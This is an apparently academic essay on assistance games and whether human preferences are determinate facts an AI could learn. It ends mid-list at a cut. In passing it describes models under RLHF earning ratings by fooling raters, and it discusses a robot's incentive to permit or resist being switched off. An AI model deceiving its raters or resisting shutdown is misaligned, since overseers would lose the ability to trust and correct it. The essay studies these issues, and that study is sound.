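# Whether human preferences are determinate facts that an AI could be uncertain about

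## How assistance games treat preferences as unknown facts

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing what the person wants. It addresses an old problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to act as people intend, which is that people are bad at writing down their own objectives. An engineer who rewards a vacuum robot for each bit of dirt it picks up may end up with a robot that dumps the dirt out and picks it up again. In an assistance game, nobody writes the objective down. The machine has to serve whatever objective the person has, which it treats as an unknown quantity and estimates from what the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its standard form and its original name.

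Assistance games are attractive mostly for safety reasons, but they assume that people have preferences for the machine to estimate. If what a person wants is a settled fact, like their height, a machine can be uncertain about it and learn. If wants are vague, or form only when somebody asks, it is much less clear what the machine would be uncertain about. Economists, psychologists and philosophers were arguing over whether human preferences are settled in this sense long before anyone proposed building a machine that relies on the answer.

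### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, with higher numbers for what someone wants more. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and infers the reward function that the behaviour seems to serve.

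Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give two reasons why the inverse method, in which a robot watches a person, infers their reward function and adopts it, does not solve the problem by itself. First, a robot that adopts the reward function of someone who makes coffee every morning will try to get coffee for itself instead of for the person. Second, the method assumes that the person acts alone and efficiently. Someone who hopes for help tomorrow would do better to slow down, explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are, but a robot that reads all behaviour as efficient coffee-making cannot recognise that it is being taught. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note in passing that a given stretch of behaviour usually fits many reward functions, and that some earlier algorithms used a rule of thumb to pick one.

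### The 2016 definition

Their alternative is a game with two players, a human H and a robot R, in which the human's reward function scores both. In symbols the game is

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

where

- S is the set of states the world can be in, and Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot;
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ after both have acted in state s;
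- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward for a state and a pair of actions, given one particular parameter θ from that set;
- P₀(s₀, θ) is a probability distribution over starting states and reward parameters;
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The game starts with a random draw from P₀, which sets both the starting state and the reward parameters, θ. Under the game's definition, only the human observes θ, but both players know the distribution it was drawn from. At each step, both players see the current state and act, they receive the same reward, and the game moves to the next state. The definition describes the reward parameters as "static", so θ stays the same throughout the game.

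The symbol θ represents everything a person wants. It can be a single number or a very long list of numbers, but its value is set before the first move and does not depend on anything that happens in the game.

Because the two players share a score, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without teaching or learning being added as a separate goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that, to act optimally, the robot needs only the current state and its belief about θ, which is a probability for each value θ might have. These probabilities add up to one because, on the usual reading, exactly one of the candidate values is true.

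### Paperclips and staples

The paper's own example is small enough to work by hand. A human and a robot make office supplies. If they make p paperclips and q staples, the reward is

θp + (1 − θ)q

with θ somewhere between 0 and 1. At θ = 1 only paperclips matter to this person, at θ = 0 only staples, and at 0.5 the two count equally. The robot begins with a uniform prior, meaning that it treats every value in the range as equally likely, so its average for θ is 0.5.

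The human moves first and can make two items, choosing (2,0), (1,1) or (0,2), where the first number counts paperclips. The robot then makes a larger batch: (90,0), (50,50) or (0,90). The game then ends.

Suppose the human picks whatever is best on their own turn, without considering the robot. Two paperclips are worth 2θ, one of each is worth 1, and two staples are worth 2(1 − θ). The human therefore makes two paperclips when θ is above 0.5 and two staples when it is below. One of each is a best choice only when θ is exactly 0.5, where all three options tie. If the robot sees the human make two paperclips, it rules out values of θ below 0.5. The remaining values stay equally likely, so the robot's average for θ rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A theorem in the paper shows that a robot with no further evidence to come should act as if θ were equal to this average.

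| The robot makes | Expected reward when its average for θ is 0.5 | Expected reward when its average for θ is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 45 | 67.5 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 |
| 90 staples | 45 | 22.5 |

One observation has turned a robot that would have hedged into one that makes ninety paperclips.

A human who does consider how the robot will respond can do better still. Suppose θ = 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to them and one of each is worth 1, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then conclude that θ averages 0.25 and make ninety staples, worth 45.9 to this person, instead of fifty of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 at the start but gains 4.1 later. In the best pair of policies, the human makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. At the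 lower limit, making only staples is worth 92(1 − θ) in total, which equals the 51 from making one of each and then fifty of each.

How much an action reveals therefore depends on the policy the robot attributes to the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider someone who makes one of each for any θ in the middle third of the range. If that person makes two paperclips, θ must be above two-thirds, and the robot's average estimate of θ rises to 5/6 instead of 3/4. The action and the prior are the same in both cases, but the robot makes a different assumption about how the person's preferences lead to actions. It cannot tell which assumption is correct from the two paperclips alone.

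The paper then reports a larger simulation, in which a robot learns from a human's route across a grid where some squares are worth more than others. Over 500 randomly drawn values of the reward parameter θ, humans who chose their route to teach the robot left it with a better estimate of θ than humans who went for the best square. The main measure was regret, the gap between what a robot earns acting on its estimate and what it would have earned knowing the true θ. Regret can be calculated in a simulation because the programmer has drawn a true θ.

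### Russell's three principles

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the 2016 paper, turned the idea into a general proposal for AI in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He restates its three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as it can. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Its information about them ultimately comes from human behaviour.

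In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) interprets behaviour broadly, counting commands, requests, permissions, inaction and even social structures as evidence of preferences. He defines preferences more narrowly, as preferences "among lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is a gamble that assigns a probability to each way the whole future might go. He writes that these preferences "are in us, and not in the machines", and infers that machines will necessarily be uncertain about them. The inference depends on people having within them a ranking of gambles over entire futures. This is a substantial claim about human psychology, unlike the obvious point that the preferences aren't in the machine.

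Russell also concedes that if no further evidence can ever arrive, a robot that is uncertain about θ behaves exactly like a robot with one definite objective, the average. With a uniform prior and no human to watch, the office-supplies robot makes fifty of each item, as does a robot that is certain θ is 0.5. The equivalence no longer holds once evidence can come in. If the robot first sees the human's move, its average becomes either 0.75 or 0.25, and in both cases its best batch has an expected reward of 67.5, which is 17.5 more than it would expect from acting at once.

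The safety case rests on this difference. A robot that is sure of its objective has nothing to learn from a person who reaches for the off switch, whereas an uncertain robot treats the gesture as evidence that its plan was bad for the person. Russell cites a proof that, under uncertainty, the robot's incentive to let itself be switched off is never negative. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) qualifies this result. It shows that a robot will always stay under the supervision of a fully rational person, but will stay under that of a person of limited rationality only if it explicitly models its own uncertainty about what the person wants. In both cases, the robot defers because the person's actions carry information about θ.

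### Why this needs no moral facts

In an assistance game, the machine is uncertain about a psychological fact: θ records how much one person cares about paperclips relative to staples. The game therefore doesn't depend on moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong as a matter of fact, whatever anyone thinks about them. Many philosophers reject this view, and if they are right, a machine instructed to find out what is right would have no such fact to find. But someone who thinks that "cruelty is wrong" states no fact can still agree that Alice prefers paperclips, just as they can agree that she is afraid of dogs.

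Designers still make a moral choice when they decide that machines should serve preferences. Benavoli and colleagues say in a footnote that they work within this outlook without endorsing it and may even find the restriction problematic. A person who denies moral facts can still make that choice based on what they care about. Involving more people raises further moral questions, and Russell lists among the open problems how to handle the preferences of evil individuals and how to weigh one person's interests against another's. With one person and one machine, though, the framework requires only a fact about what that person wants. For someone who denies moral facts, there is nothing else the machine could be right or wrong about.

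### When the person is still finding out

The most obvious objection to the 2016 definition is that it assumes the human sees θ, when real people often don't know what they want until they have tried a few things. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models such people. A multi-armed bandit is a stylised slot machine with several arms, each paying out at its own unknown rate. In the assistive version, the human proposes an arm, the robot sees the proposal and decides which arm to pull, and only the human sees the payout. The paper's everyday example is a person trying different ways to arrange a desk while a robot helps.

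A robot can do harm if it assumes a person already knows what they like when they are still learning. Suppose a person choosing between slot machine arms always proposes the one that has given the best rewards so far, and a robot pulls whichever arm the person has proposed most often. A little early bad luck can put the person off the better arm. The robot takes the repeated choice as a sign of what they like and keeps repeating it, so the person never gets the experience that would have corrected them. Chan and colleagues prove that in some such games the pair has a real chance of staying stuck forever. In simulations with four arms and fifty rounds, a robot with the right model of one common learning strategy raised the total reward by 2.13, while a robot that assumed the person already knew the arms' rewards lowered it by 3.95. For four of the five learning strategies they tried, help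 based on that assumption was worse than no help.

This does loosen the framework, and Russell cites it as the extension for people who don't know their own preferences. But it changes only what the person knows. The paper opens with the remark that our preferences change with experience, but they stay fixed in its mathematics. A single draw at the start sets the payout rates, as in the 2016 framework, and only the person's estimate of them changes, so the human and the robot are now both learning about the same fixed fact.

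### The assumption in recent work

The largest demonstration so far, *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), keeps the original arrangement. It trains an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. Here θ specifies every block of the finished house on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. A correct block earns one point and a wrong block loses one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than twenty possible goals. The assistant cannot see the target, so it keeps a probability for each type of block at each location, revises these probabilities as the human builds, and uses them to plan ahead. If it has made the walls too tall and the human breaks one of the extra blocks, it removes the rest.

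Participants rated the assistant trained with an assistance game 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation. Laidlaw and colleagues want to use the method for language models in place of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons or ratings of its outputs. They object that under RLHF a model can earn a good rating by fooling the rater. An assistance game scores the assistant on the true goal, so it gains nothing by fooling people. This advantage depends on having true goals to score against. For language models, they propose to supply these goals in advance, as a large collection of written task descriptions or as hidden tests that a program must pass.

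Other recent papers relax one condition or another and leave a determinate target in place:

- Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use the 2016 tuple almost unchanged. In their block-building example, a robot that reads the human's moves as plain task execution, and starts out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, will build the wrong shape whatever the human does. The cure they offer is a better reading of the moves.
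- Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, study users who turn down good suggestions because checking them takes too much effort. The user's acceptance or refusal is now a poor guide to what they value, but the value is still a hidden parameter with a prior over it.
- In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), the human simply holds one goal from a finite set and the robot cannot see which.

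The assumption that preferences stay constant over time is easier to drop. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) criticises alignment methods for treating human feedback as static when preferences shift, and Russell asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the person of 2035. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let θ take a new value in every round, but the entire sequence is fixed before play begins, and the human sees each value as it comes up. They prove that if the next preference may depend on what has already happened between human and assistant, there are fundamental limits on how well any assistant can learn to help. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, let the assistant influence the user's values. In their framework, the user still has an exact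 position in a space of values at each moment, and misalignment is the distance between that position and the assistant's model of it.

Benavoli and colleagues come closest to questioning the assumption that preferences are determinate facts. They allow a person to find two options incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. They show that someone who has to choose between such options on a questionnaire may answer differently on different days, and so look irrational to the machine.

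In all the others, there is a right answer for the machine to find. Sometimes its source is clear. In the Minecraft study, the researchers picked the house, and players in the sessions that produced the training data saw a transparent blueprint of it over their screens. Someone planning their own house may have only a rough picture, a few firm dislikes, and a view about the roof that they will form when they see one. An assistant could try to predict what they would choose, what they would say if asked, or how they would feel about the house after living there for a year, and these could differ. Something in the person's brain may or may not already settle the matter. The mathematics is the same in every case because it requires only that θ have a value, which leaves open what fact about the person θ represents.

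## What it means for a preference to be determinate

Someone who says that there is a fact about what Alice wants could mean four different things:

- Prior existence: Alice had the preference before anyone asked her about it.
- Uniqueness: exactly one ranking of the options is hers, and no other describes her equally well.
- Completeness: her ranking covers every pair of options. For any two, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
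- Stability: her ranking stays the same when somebody words the question differently or asks it again next year.

In the simplest picture, Alice carries something like a price list in her head, and the four go together. But any of them can hold while another fails. A man who loved tea at twenty and drinks only coffee at forty had a preference at both ages before anyone asked, so his preferences existed beforehand but weren't stable. Someone could also be consistent without having had the preference beforehand, if they worked out what they wanted from a few firm principles. Similarly, few people have the answer to 17 × 24 in their heads, but anyone who works it out correctly gets 408, whatever the day or the wording.

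A person's preference ranking can also be unique without being complete. Suppose Alice prefers medicine to law and law to banking, but has no attitude at all about how dentistry compares with any of them. Only one ranking describes her correctly, and it is incomplete. A ranking can also be complete without being unique, for example if it depends on a vague word. The philosopher John Broome, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), retells an example from Luke Elson, who prefers to take his holidays in large countries. Elson ranks any large country above any country that isn't large, and size makes no further difference to him. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. If France counts as large, he prefers it to Ireland. If it doesn't, he is indifferent between them. Both rankings cover the pair, but nothing about Elson,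 France or the English language determines where "large" begins, so nothing determines which ranking is his.

### Five conditions that look alike

A person who shrugs when asked what they want could be in any of several conditions, and from outside they are easy to confuse.

| Condition | Is there a true answer to "which does she prefer, or is she indifferent?" | Would knowing every fact supply one? |
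|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Yes, but somebody doesn't know it | Yes |
| Underdetermination | Perhaps; the available evidence fits several answers | Only if there is one |
| Indeterminacy | No single answer is true | No |
| Incompleteness | The true answer is "none of these" | It would reveal the gap |
| Change | Yes, but a different one at different times | Yes, with a date attached |

Underdetermination and indeterminacy are the pair that people most often mix up. Underdetermination is a shortage of evidence. In the office-supplies game, a robot that sees the human make two paperclips can't tell whether θ is 0.6 or 0.9, although θ has an exact value. Indeterminacy is a shortage of facts. Ruth Chang's chapter in the same volume uses the actor Jason Statham as a borderline case of "bald". Someone could count every hair on his head and still have no answer to whether he is bald, because the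 word has no exact boundary. (Some philosophers think it does have one, at a number of hairs that nobody could ever discover. On their view this is ignorance after all, of an incurable kind.)

### The durian

Stuart Russell's favourite example of not knowing what one wants is durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he said that he had never tried it and didn't know whether he would like it, which left him "genuinely uncertain" about his own "preference structure". He gave this as one reason why nobody can build the right objective into a machine in advance.

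Russell seems simply not to know his own preference. His senses of smell and taste presumably already determine whether a first mouthful would please or revolt him, and he could find out by taking one bite. The slot-machine model of Chan and colleagues, in which a person learns fixed payout rates by trying the arms, fits this case well.

Russell's uncertainty about whether he would enjoy durian may not be uncertainty about a preference. He already prefers pleasant tastes to foul ones. On his own definition, preferences rank complete futures, and he can rank a future in which he enjoys a durian against one in which it disgusts him without tasting anything. He doesn't know how his body would react to the fruit, which someone who understood his sense of smell well enough could predict. The example therefore shows that people can be uncertain about something already settled, but it gives little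 reason to think that their preferences in general are settled. Even his reaction to durian might depend on whether a friend had just praised the fruit or said it smelled bad.

### The small-improvement argument

Thomas Raleigh's *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* quotes an example of Chang's in which someone can become either a corporate lawyer or a philosopher, with details that make it as plausible as possible that neither career is better. The two careers don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, an extra $1,000 on the lawyer's salary should make the legal career better, and it doesn't seem to.

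Put in terms of preferences, with Alice making the choice, the argument runs as follows:

1. Alice doesn't prefer law to philosophy, and she doesn't prefer philosophy to law.
2. She prefers law with the extra $1,000 to law without it.
3. She doesn't prefer law with the extra $1,000 to philosophy.
4. If she were indifferent between law and philosophy, then anything she prefers to law she would also prefer to philosophy.
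5. By steps 2 and 4, indifference would make her prefer the better-paid law job to philosophy. By step 3 she doesn't, so she isn't indifferent.
6. She therefore neither prefers one of the two careers nor is indifferent between them. Her preferences are incomplete.

Ronald de Sousa first argued this way in 1974, using the example of a woman weighing her virtue against $1,000 and then against $1,500. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) cites experimental work by Messerli and Reuter suggesting that real people make judgments of this kind too.

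Raleigh's objection concerns step 4, which is a form of transitivity, the principle that preferences carry over from one comparison to the next. Someone who is sure that preferences are complete can accept steps 1 to 3, conclude that Alice must be indifferent between law and philosophy, and reject step 4. Decision theorists usually treat completeness and transitivity as equally basic, so the argument alone gives no reason to give up one rather than the other. Raleigh is right about the logic, but the problem remains for an assistance game, because any reward function satisfies both principles. If law and philosophy have the same number and the better-paid law job has a higher number than law, then the better-paid job also has a higher number than philosophy. No reward function fits a person of whom steps 1 to 3 are literally true, whichever principle one drops.

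Anyone who wants to keep the reward function therefore has to deny that steps 1 to 3 are literally true of people like Alice. Chang rejects the two well-known ways of doing that.

### Parity, vagueness and ignorance

Chang accepts the argument but thinks Alice's two careers can be compared. She holds that they are "on a par", meaning that neither is better than the other, yet they are not equally good. Parity would be a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Her work is mostly about which option is better, but Raleigh points out that she explicitly extends it to preferences, where parity would be a fourth attitude a person can take to two options.

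One of Chang's arguments for comparability, which Andersson and Herlitz summarise, concerns a novelist and a poet who seem to be in the same position as the two careers. She imagines making the novelist slightly worse in one respect, repeatedly, until the novelist is very bad. The poet is clearly better than this last novelist, so the two are comparable. Chang thinks that a small change in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, the poet must also be comparable with every earlier novelist in the chain, including the original. Several philosophers doubt this. Vague words lead people astray in long chains of small steps, as in the ancient puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand one at a time.

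Broome thinks vagueness explains the hard cases too. He asks his readers to compare a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. Colours near the red end are definitely redder than the orange, those near the purple end definitely aren't, and some in the middle are borderline. A "sharpening" makes "redder" precise by drawing an exact line through the borderline region, and a statement is definitely true when it is true on every sharpening. Similarly, it is definitely true that Alice prefers law, prefers philosophy or is indifferent, although none of the three is definitely true on its own. This undermines the small-improvement argument, because Alice's reluctance to say that she prefers the better-paid law job to philosophy may show only that she doesn't definitely prefer it, which is a weaker claim than step 3. Nicolas Espinoza objects on these grounds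 in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument can't be used to distinguish incomparability from vagueness.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, use language to make a broader case for completeness. They argue that all comparative expressions, including verb phrases such as "like at least as much", follow the same logic as "at least as tall as". Whenever the comparison makes sense for two things, one is at least as tall, as good or as well liked as the other. If they are right, Alice must like one of the two careers at least as much as the other, and her difficulty must come from vagueness or ignorance.

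One of Chang's two objections to treating hard comparisons as vague is that an arbitrary decision doesn't settle them. If people agree to count Statham as bald, no question about his baldness remains, but if Alice arbitrarily declares law the better career, the question of how the careers compare is as open as before. Chang says this holds even when little is at stake, as when a teacher compares two very different finger paintings. The objection seems stronger for what is better than for what Alice prefers. She can be wrong about which career is better, but once she has picked one and warmed to it, she may have the preference that she lacked before.

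The other objection concerns sequences of choices. Suppose Alice has the better-paid law job, swaps it for philosophy, and later swaps philosophy for law without the extra $1,000. Neither swap looks like a mistake, but she ends up with a clearly worse job than she started with. On Broome's account, she has definitely gone wrong. Every sharpening ranks the better-paid law job above philosophy or philosophy above the worse-paid law job, so on every sharpening at least one swap was for the worse, even if it is indeterminate which. Chang thinks Alice may have done nothing wrong. In her view, people facing hard choices are free to change direction in life, even when they lose something by it.

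The remaining explanation is ignorance. Raleigh cites Donald Regan, who argued that a fully rational person would never be justified in the judgments behind steps 1 to 3, and should conclude only that she is uncertain how the options compare. This is quite plausible for careers, since Alice hasn't lived either life. Chang responds with an example in which someone tastes apple pie and lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier. A dollop of whipped cream improves the pie, but they still don't find it tastier than the sorbet. If the improvement is too slight to notice, we can add a second dollop and some cinnamon. There are no further facts about the desserts to wait for, and people are normally the authority on what tastes better to them at that moment. Explaining this case by ignorance requires an exact truth about which dessert the person likes more, which they don't know even though they have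 just eaten both. That is possible, but it needs some account of what would make it true.

In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang describes her case for parity as an argument by elimination, so it is only as strong as her case against the alternatives. The dessert example makes ignorance look unlikely as a general explanation. Her case against vagueness is less convincing, at least for preferences.

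### The same numbers, read three ways

These explanations are hard for an observer to tell apart. For example, suppose Alice cares about money and interest. Law scores 8 for money and 4 for interest, philosophy scores 4 for money and 8 for interest, and the extra $1,000 raises law's money score to 8.5. Her total for each career depends on how much weight money gets. Suppose also that everything known about her is consistent with any weight from 0.4 to 0.6.

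| Weight on money | Law | Law with $1,000 more | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.25 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 5.6 |

The extra money makes law better at every weight, but whether law then beats philosophy depends on the weight. If the problem is ignorance, one weight in the range represents Alice's preferences, but nobody knows which. If her preferences are incomplete, the whole range represents them, and she prefers one option to another only when it ranks higher at every weight. A model of parity would use much the same arithmetic but add the claim that the careers are still comparable. If her preferences are vague, each weight is an acceptable way to make them precise, and no fact makes one weight the correct one.

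A robot built like the one in the office-supplies game would treat all the weights as equally likely and act on the average, 0.5. It would score the better-paid law job at 6.25 and philosophy at 6.0, and sign her up for law. That is a reasonable bet if she has an exact weight that nobody knows. If she has no exact weight, the robot has chosen law because of an extra $1,000, even though her preferences don't make that amount decisive.

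### What kind of thing a preference is

Whether a preference could plausibly have a hidden exact weight depends on how we define "preference". Raleigh mentions a review that found thirty definitions in use. Most belong to one of three families.

Economists most often equate preferences with patterns in what people actually choose. On this view, Alice has no preference between two careers that nobody has offered her, so prior existence and completeness mostly fail. A short record of choices will also usually fit more than one ranking. A broader version counts what she would choose if offered each pair. Prior existence and completeness are then easy to satisfy, because a person who has to pick will pick something, even if she doesn't prefer it. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage suggested a test for preference, which is to add a small bonus to one option and see whether it decides the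 choice. Stability is another problem, since her pick may depend on how the offer is made. If it does, it is unclear which of her picks shows her one true ranking.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, calls the choice-based view completely untenable. He thinks preferences are mental states, namely a person's judgments that one thing is better than another, all things considered. On this view, prior existence and uniqueness are likely wherever Alice has thought the matter through, but completeness is very unlikely, because nobody has weighed up every pair of options, let alone every pair of gambles over entire futures. Stability depends on how settled her judgments are. Russell also seems to treat preferences as mental. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he described a request for coffee as "just a little local manifestation" of a much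 larger preference structure inside the person, though Hausman's account gives no reason to expect a structure that large.

Francesco Guala (2019), in *Preferences*, rejects both options and argues that preferences are dispositions that depend on what a person believes. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, as a glass tends to break when dropped, and different inner mechanisms can produce the same disposition. This view supports prior existence, since a glass is fragile before anyone drops it and Russell may be disposed to love durian before he tastes one. It also makes near-completeness plausible, but uniqueness and stability are more doubtful. If Alice tends to choose law when people ask about salaries and philosophy when they ask about Monday mornings, she has two real dispositions, and neither is obviously *the* preference.

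Erik Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, argues that economics doesn't need an explicit definition of preference of the kind Hausman wants. That may well be right for economics. A machine that acts on someone's behalf is in a different position, because its success depends on matching whatever the word refers to. (Two more candidates, the best overall interpretation of a person and a signal in the brain, come up later.)

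### Which of the four an assistance game can do without

The plain assistance game assumes all four claims. It assumes prior existence and uniqueness because θ is drawn once at the start, completeness because the reward function is numerical, and stability because θ stays fixed. Some of these assumptions are much easier to relax than others.

Stability over time is probably the easiest to give up. Russell already accepts that preferences change, since newborn babies lack the preferences of adults and people seem to absorb many of theirs from those around them. A designer can give θ a date, but must then answer Russell's question of which year's version of the person to serve. Losing stability across wordings is worse, because the robot would need to know which wording reveals the real θ. If no wording is more correct than the others, θ is not unique either.

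The game could also work without completeness. Instead of one reward function, θ could specify a set of them, like the range of weights above. Which set is Alice's would still be a fact the robot could learn. The usual rule for choosing with such a set, which Andersson and Herlitz take from the economist Amartya Sen, is to pick an option that isn't worse than any alternative. The robot would leave the choice between law and philosophy to Alice and rule out only clearly inferior jobs. But this rule alone allows the two swaps that cost Alice $1,000. Designers would face the dispute between Broome and Chang when deciding whether a good assistant should warn her at the second swap.

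It is harder to drop the requirement that a preference exist before the robot asks about it. If Alice forms her preference only when the question comes up, the robot can still try to predict it, and the prediction can be right or wrong. This works as long as she would form the same preference however the robot asked. If the wording of the question affects her preference, the robot partly determines what its prediction will be judged against.

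The mathematics depends most on uniqueness, the assumption that exactly one value of θ describes Alice. When a robot gives a 70 per cent probability to θ being above 0.5, it is estimating the chance that something is true of her. If several values described her equally well, some above 0.5 and others below, even a robot that knew every fact about her could not identify a single correct value. The robot's regret would also have no definite size, because there would be no single true θ to measure it against.

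## Why behaviour alone does not fix what a person wants

In the office-supplies game, a robot that saw two paperclips reached a different estimate of θ depending on how it thought the person's preferences led to their actions. A robot that doesn't know how preferences lead to actions has to infer both the preferences and that process from behaviour alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of behaviour can separate the two, because every reward function fits everything a person does if the robot is free to choose a process to match.

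### Planners and compatible pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann call the process a planner and write it as p. A planner turns a reward function R into a policy, p(R), which is how someone with those wants and habits of thought would act. The perfectly rational planner produces the policy that earns the most reward. Other planners produce the behaviour of someone who puts things off, forgets things they know or overrates whatever is in front of them. A human planner presumably includes all of these flaws.

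Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and policies are deterministic. A pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p maps reward functions to policies, is *compatible* with a person's policy π if p(R) = π. To learn what the person wants, the robot has to identify the right compatible pair, or at least the right R.

Unlike any real robot, the robot in this set-up knows how the world works and knows the person's entire policy, including what they would do in situations that never come up. It can already predict every action, so it would learn nothing by watching for longer or asking questions. Saying "I like cake" is also an action, and the policy already includes the person's answer to every possible question.

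The central theorem has two parts. The first is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. One such planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives. The second is that if a planner can output π, some reward function makes it do so, which is true by the definition of "can". Armstrong and Mindermann describe both proofs as trivial. Together, the two parts mean that a person's behaviour puts no restriction on R and hardly any on p.

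The same gap appears if the robot reasons with probabilities. To learn about R from π, it needs the probability of seeing π given R, which is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. The last term is the robot's opinion about how people turn wants into actions before it has seen anybody act. Without that opinion the formula has no value.

Armstrong opens an informal version of the argument by declaring that humans have no values unless one makes strong assumptions about their rationality. This is a stronger claim than the theorem, which shows that the evidence underdetermines what a person wants but leaves open whether some further fact makes one compatible pair the true one. An economist who equates preferences with patterns of choice can avoid this problem, since on that view whatever Alice picks is what she prefers. But this definition stipulates the planner.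 It also makes it impossible for Alice to choose against her own preferences, so an assistant would never find a mistake to help her with.

### Cake and fruit

Suppose Alice's world contains one decision, between cake and fruit, and she always takes the cake. These are some of the pairs compatible with her policy:

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Description of Alice | Better dessert for her |
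|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | She wants nothing and takes cake anyway | Neither |
| Greedy: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | She wants to do exactly what she does | Cake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | She wants to avoid exactly what she does | Fruit |
| Indifferent | −1 | 1 | She hates cake, loves fruit and is stuck in a habit | Fruit |
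| Tempted: adds 1 to the reward of anything sweet, then takes the highest | −0.2 | 0.6 | She would rather eat fruit but can't resist sugar | Fruit |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. Anyone can build them for any policy, however complicated, without knowing anything about the person. The indifferent planner produces the policy whatever the reward function is, so the reward can be zero everywhere. The greedy planner is paired with a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else. The third pair negates both parts of the second, and the two minus signs cancel.

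People often explain each other's behaviour the way the last row does, and that explanation may well be true of Alice. But her behaviour supports all the rows equally.

Suppose an assistant orders dessert for her. If cake is worth 1 to her and fruit −1, ordering fruit loses her 2 points compared with ordering cake. If the values are reversed, ordering cake loses her 2. No mistake can lose her more than this, because all rewards lie between −1 and 1. An assistant that tosses a coin gets her 0 on average in either case, which is only 1 less than the right dessert would give her.

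No other strategy has a better worst case. If the assistant orders cake with probability q, its expected loss is 2(1 − q) when she loves cake and 2q when she loves fruit. The two losses add up to 2, so one of them is at least 1.

The dessert example is a small instance of a general bound, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on agents that receive a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy an assistant follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. Let D be the widest gap that any reward function puts between the best policy and the worst. The negative of that reward function swaps best and worst, so a policy that falls short of the best by x under the original falls short by D − x under the negative. At least one of these shortfalls must be half of D or more.

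The bound concerns the worst case, and an assistant with some opinion about planners can expect to do better. Suppose it thinks Alice is equally likely to love cake and hate fruit or the reverse. It also gives a probability g to her taking the dessert she likes best, and 1 − g to her taking the one she likes least. After she takes the cake, the probability that she loves cake is

g × ½ ÷ (g × ½ + (1 − g) × ½) = g

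If the assistant was 95 per cent sure at the start that Alice picks what she likes, it is now 95 per cent sure that she likes cake. It is still 95 per cent sure after she has taken cake a thousand times, because both explanations predicted those choices equally well. All its confidence about her tastes comes from what it assumed about her planner.

### Why a preference for simple hypotheses does not help

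Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, so scientists usually draw the simplest curve that fits. A robot could apply the same rule, known as Occam's razor, and choose the simplest compatible pair. "She wants the opposite of everything she does" is not a natural first guess, so one might expect simplicity to rule out the degenerate pairs.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of the thing. A long row of nines has low complexity because a short program can print it. A long row of random digits has high complexity because no program that prints it is much shorter than one that lists every digit.

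The degenerate pairs turn out to be very simple by this measure, because a few short steps lead to them from any other compatible pair. The steps come from a list of six basic operations:

- f₁ attaches the zero reward function to a planner.
- f₂ attaches the greedy planner to a reward function.
- f₃ runs a planner on a reward function to get the policy.
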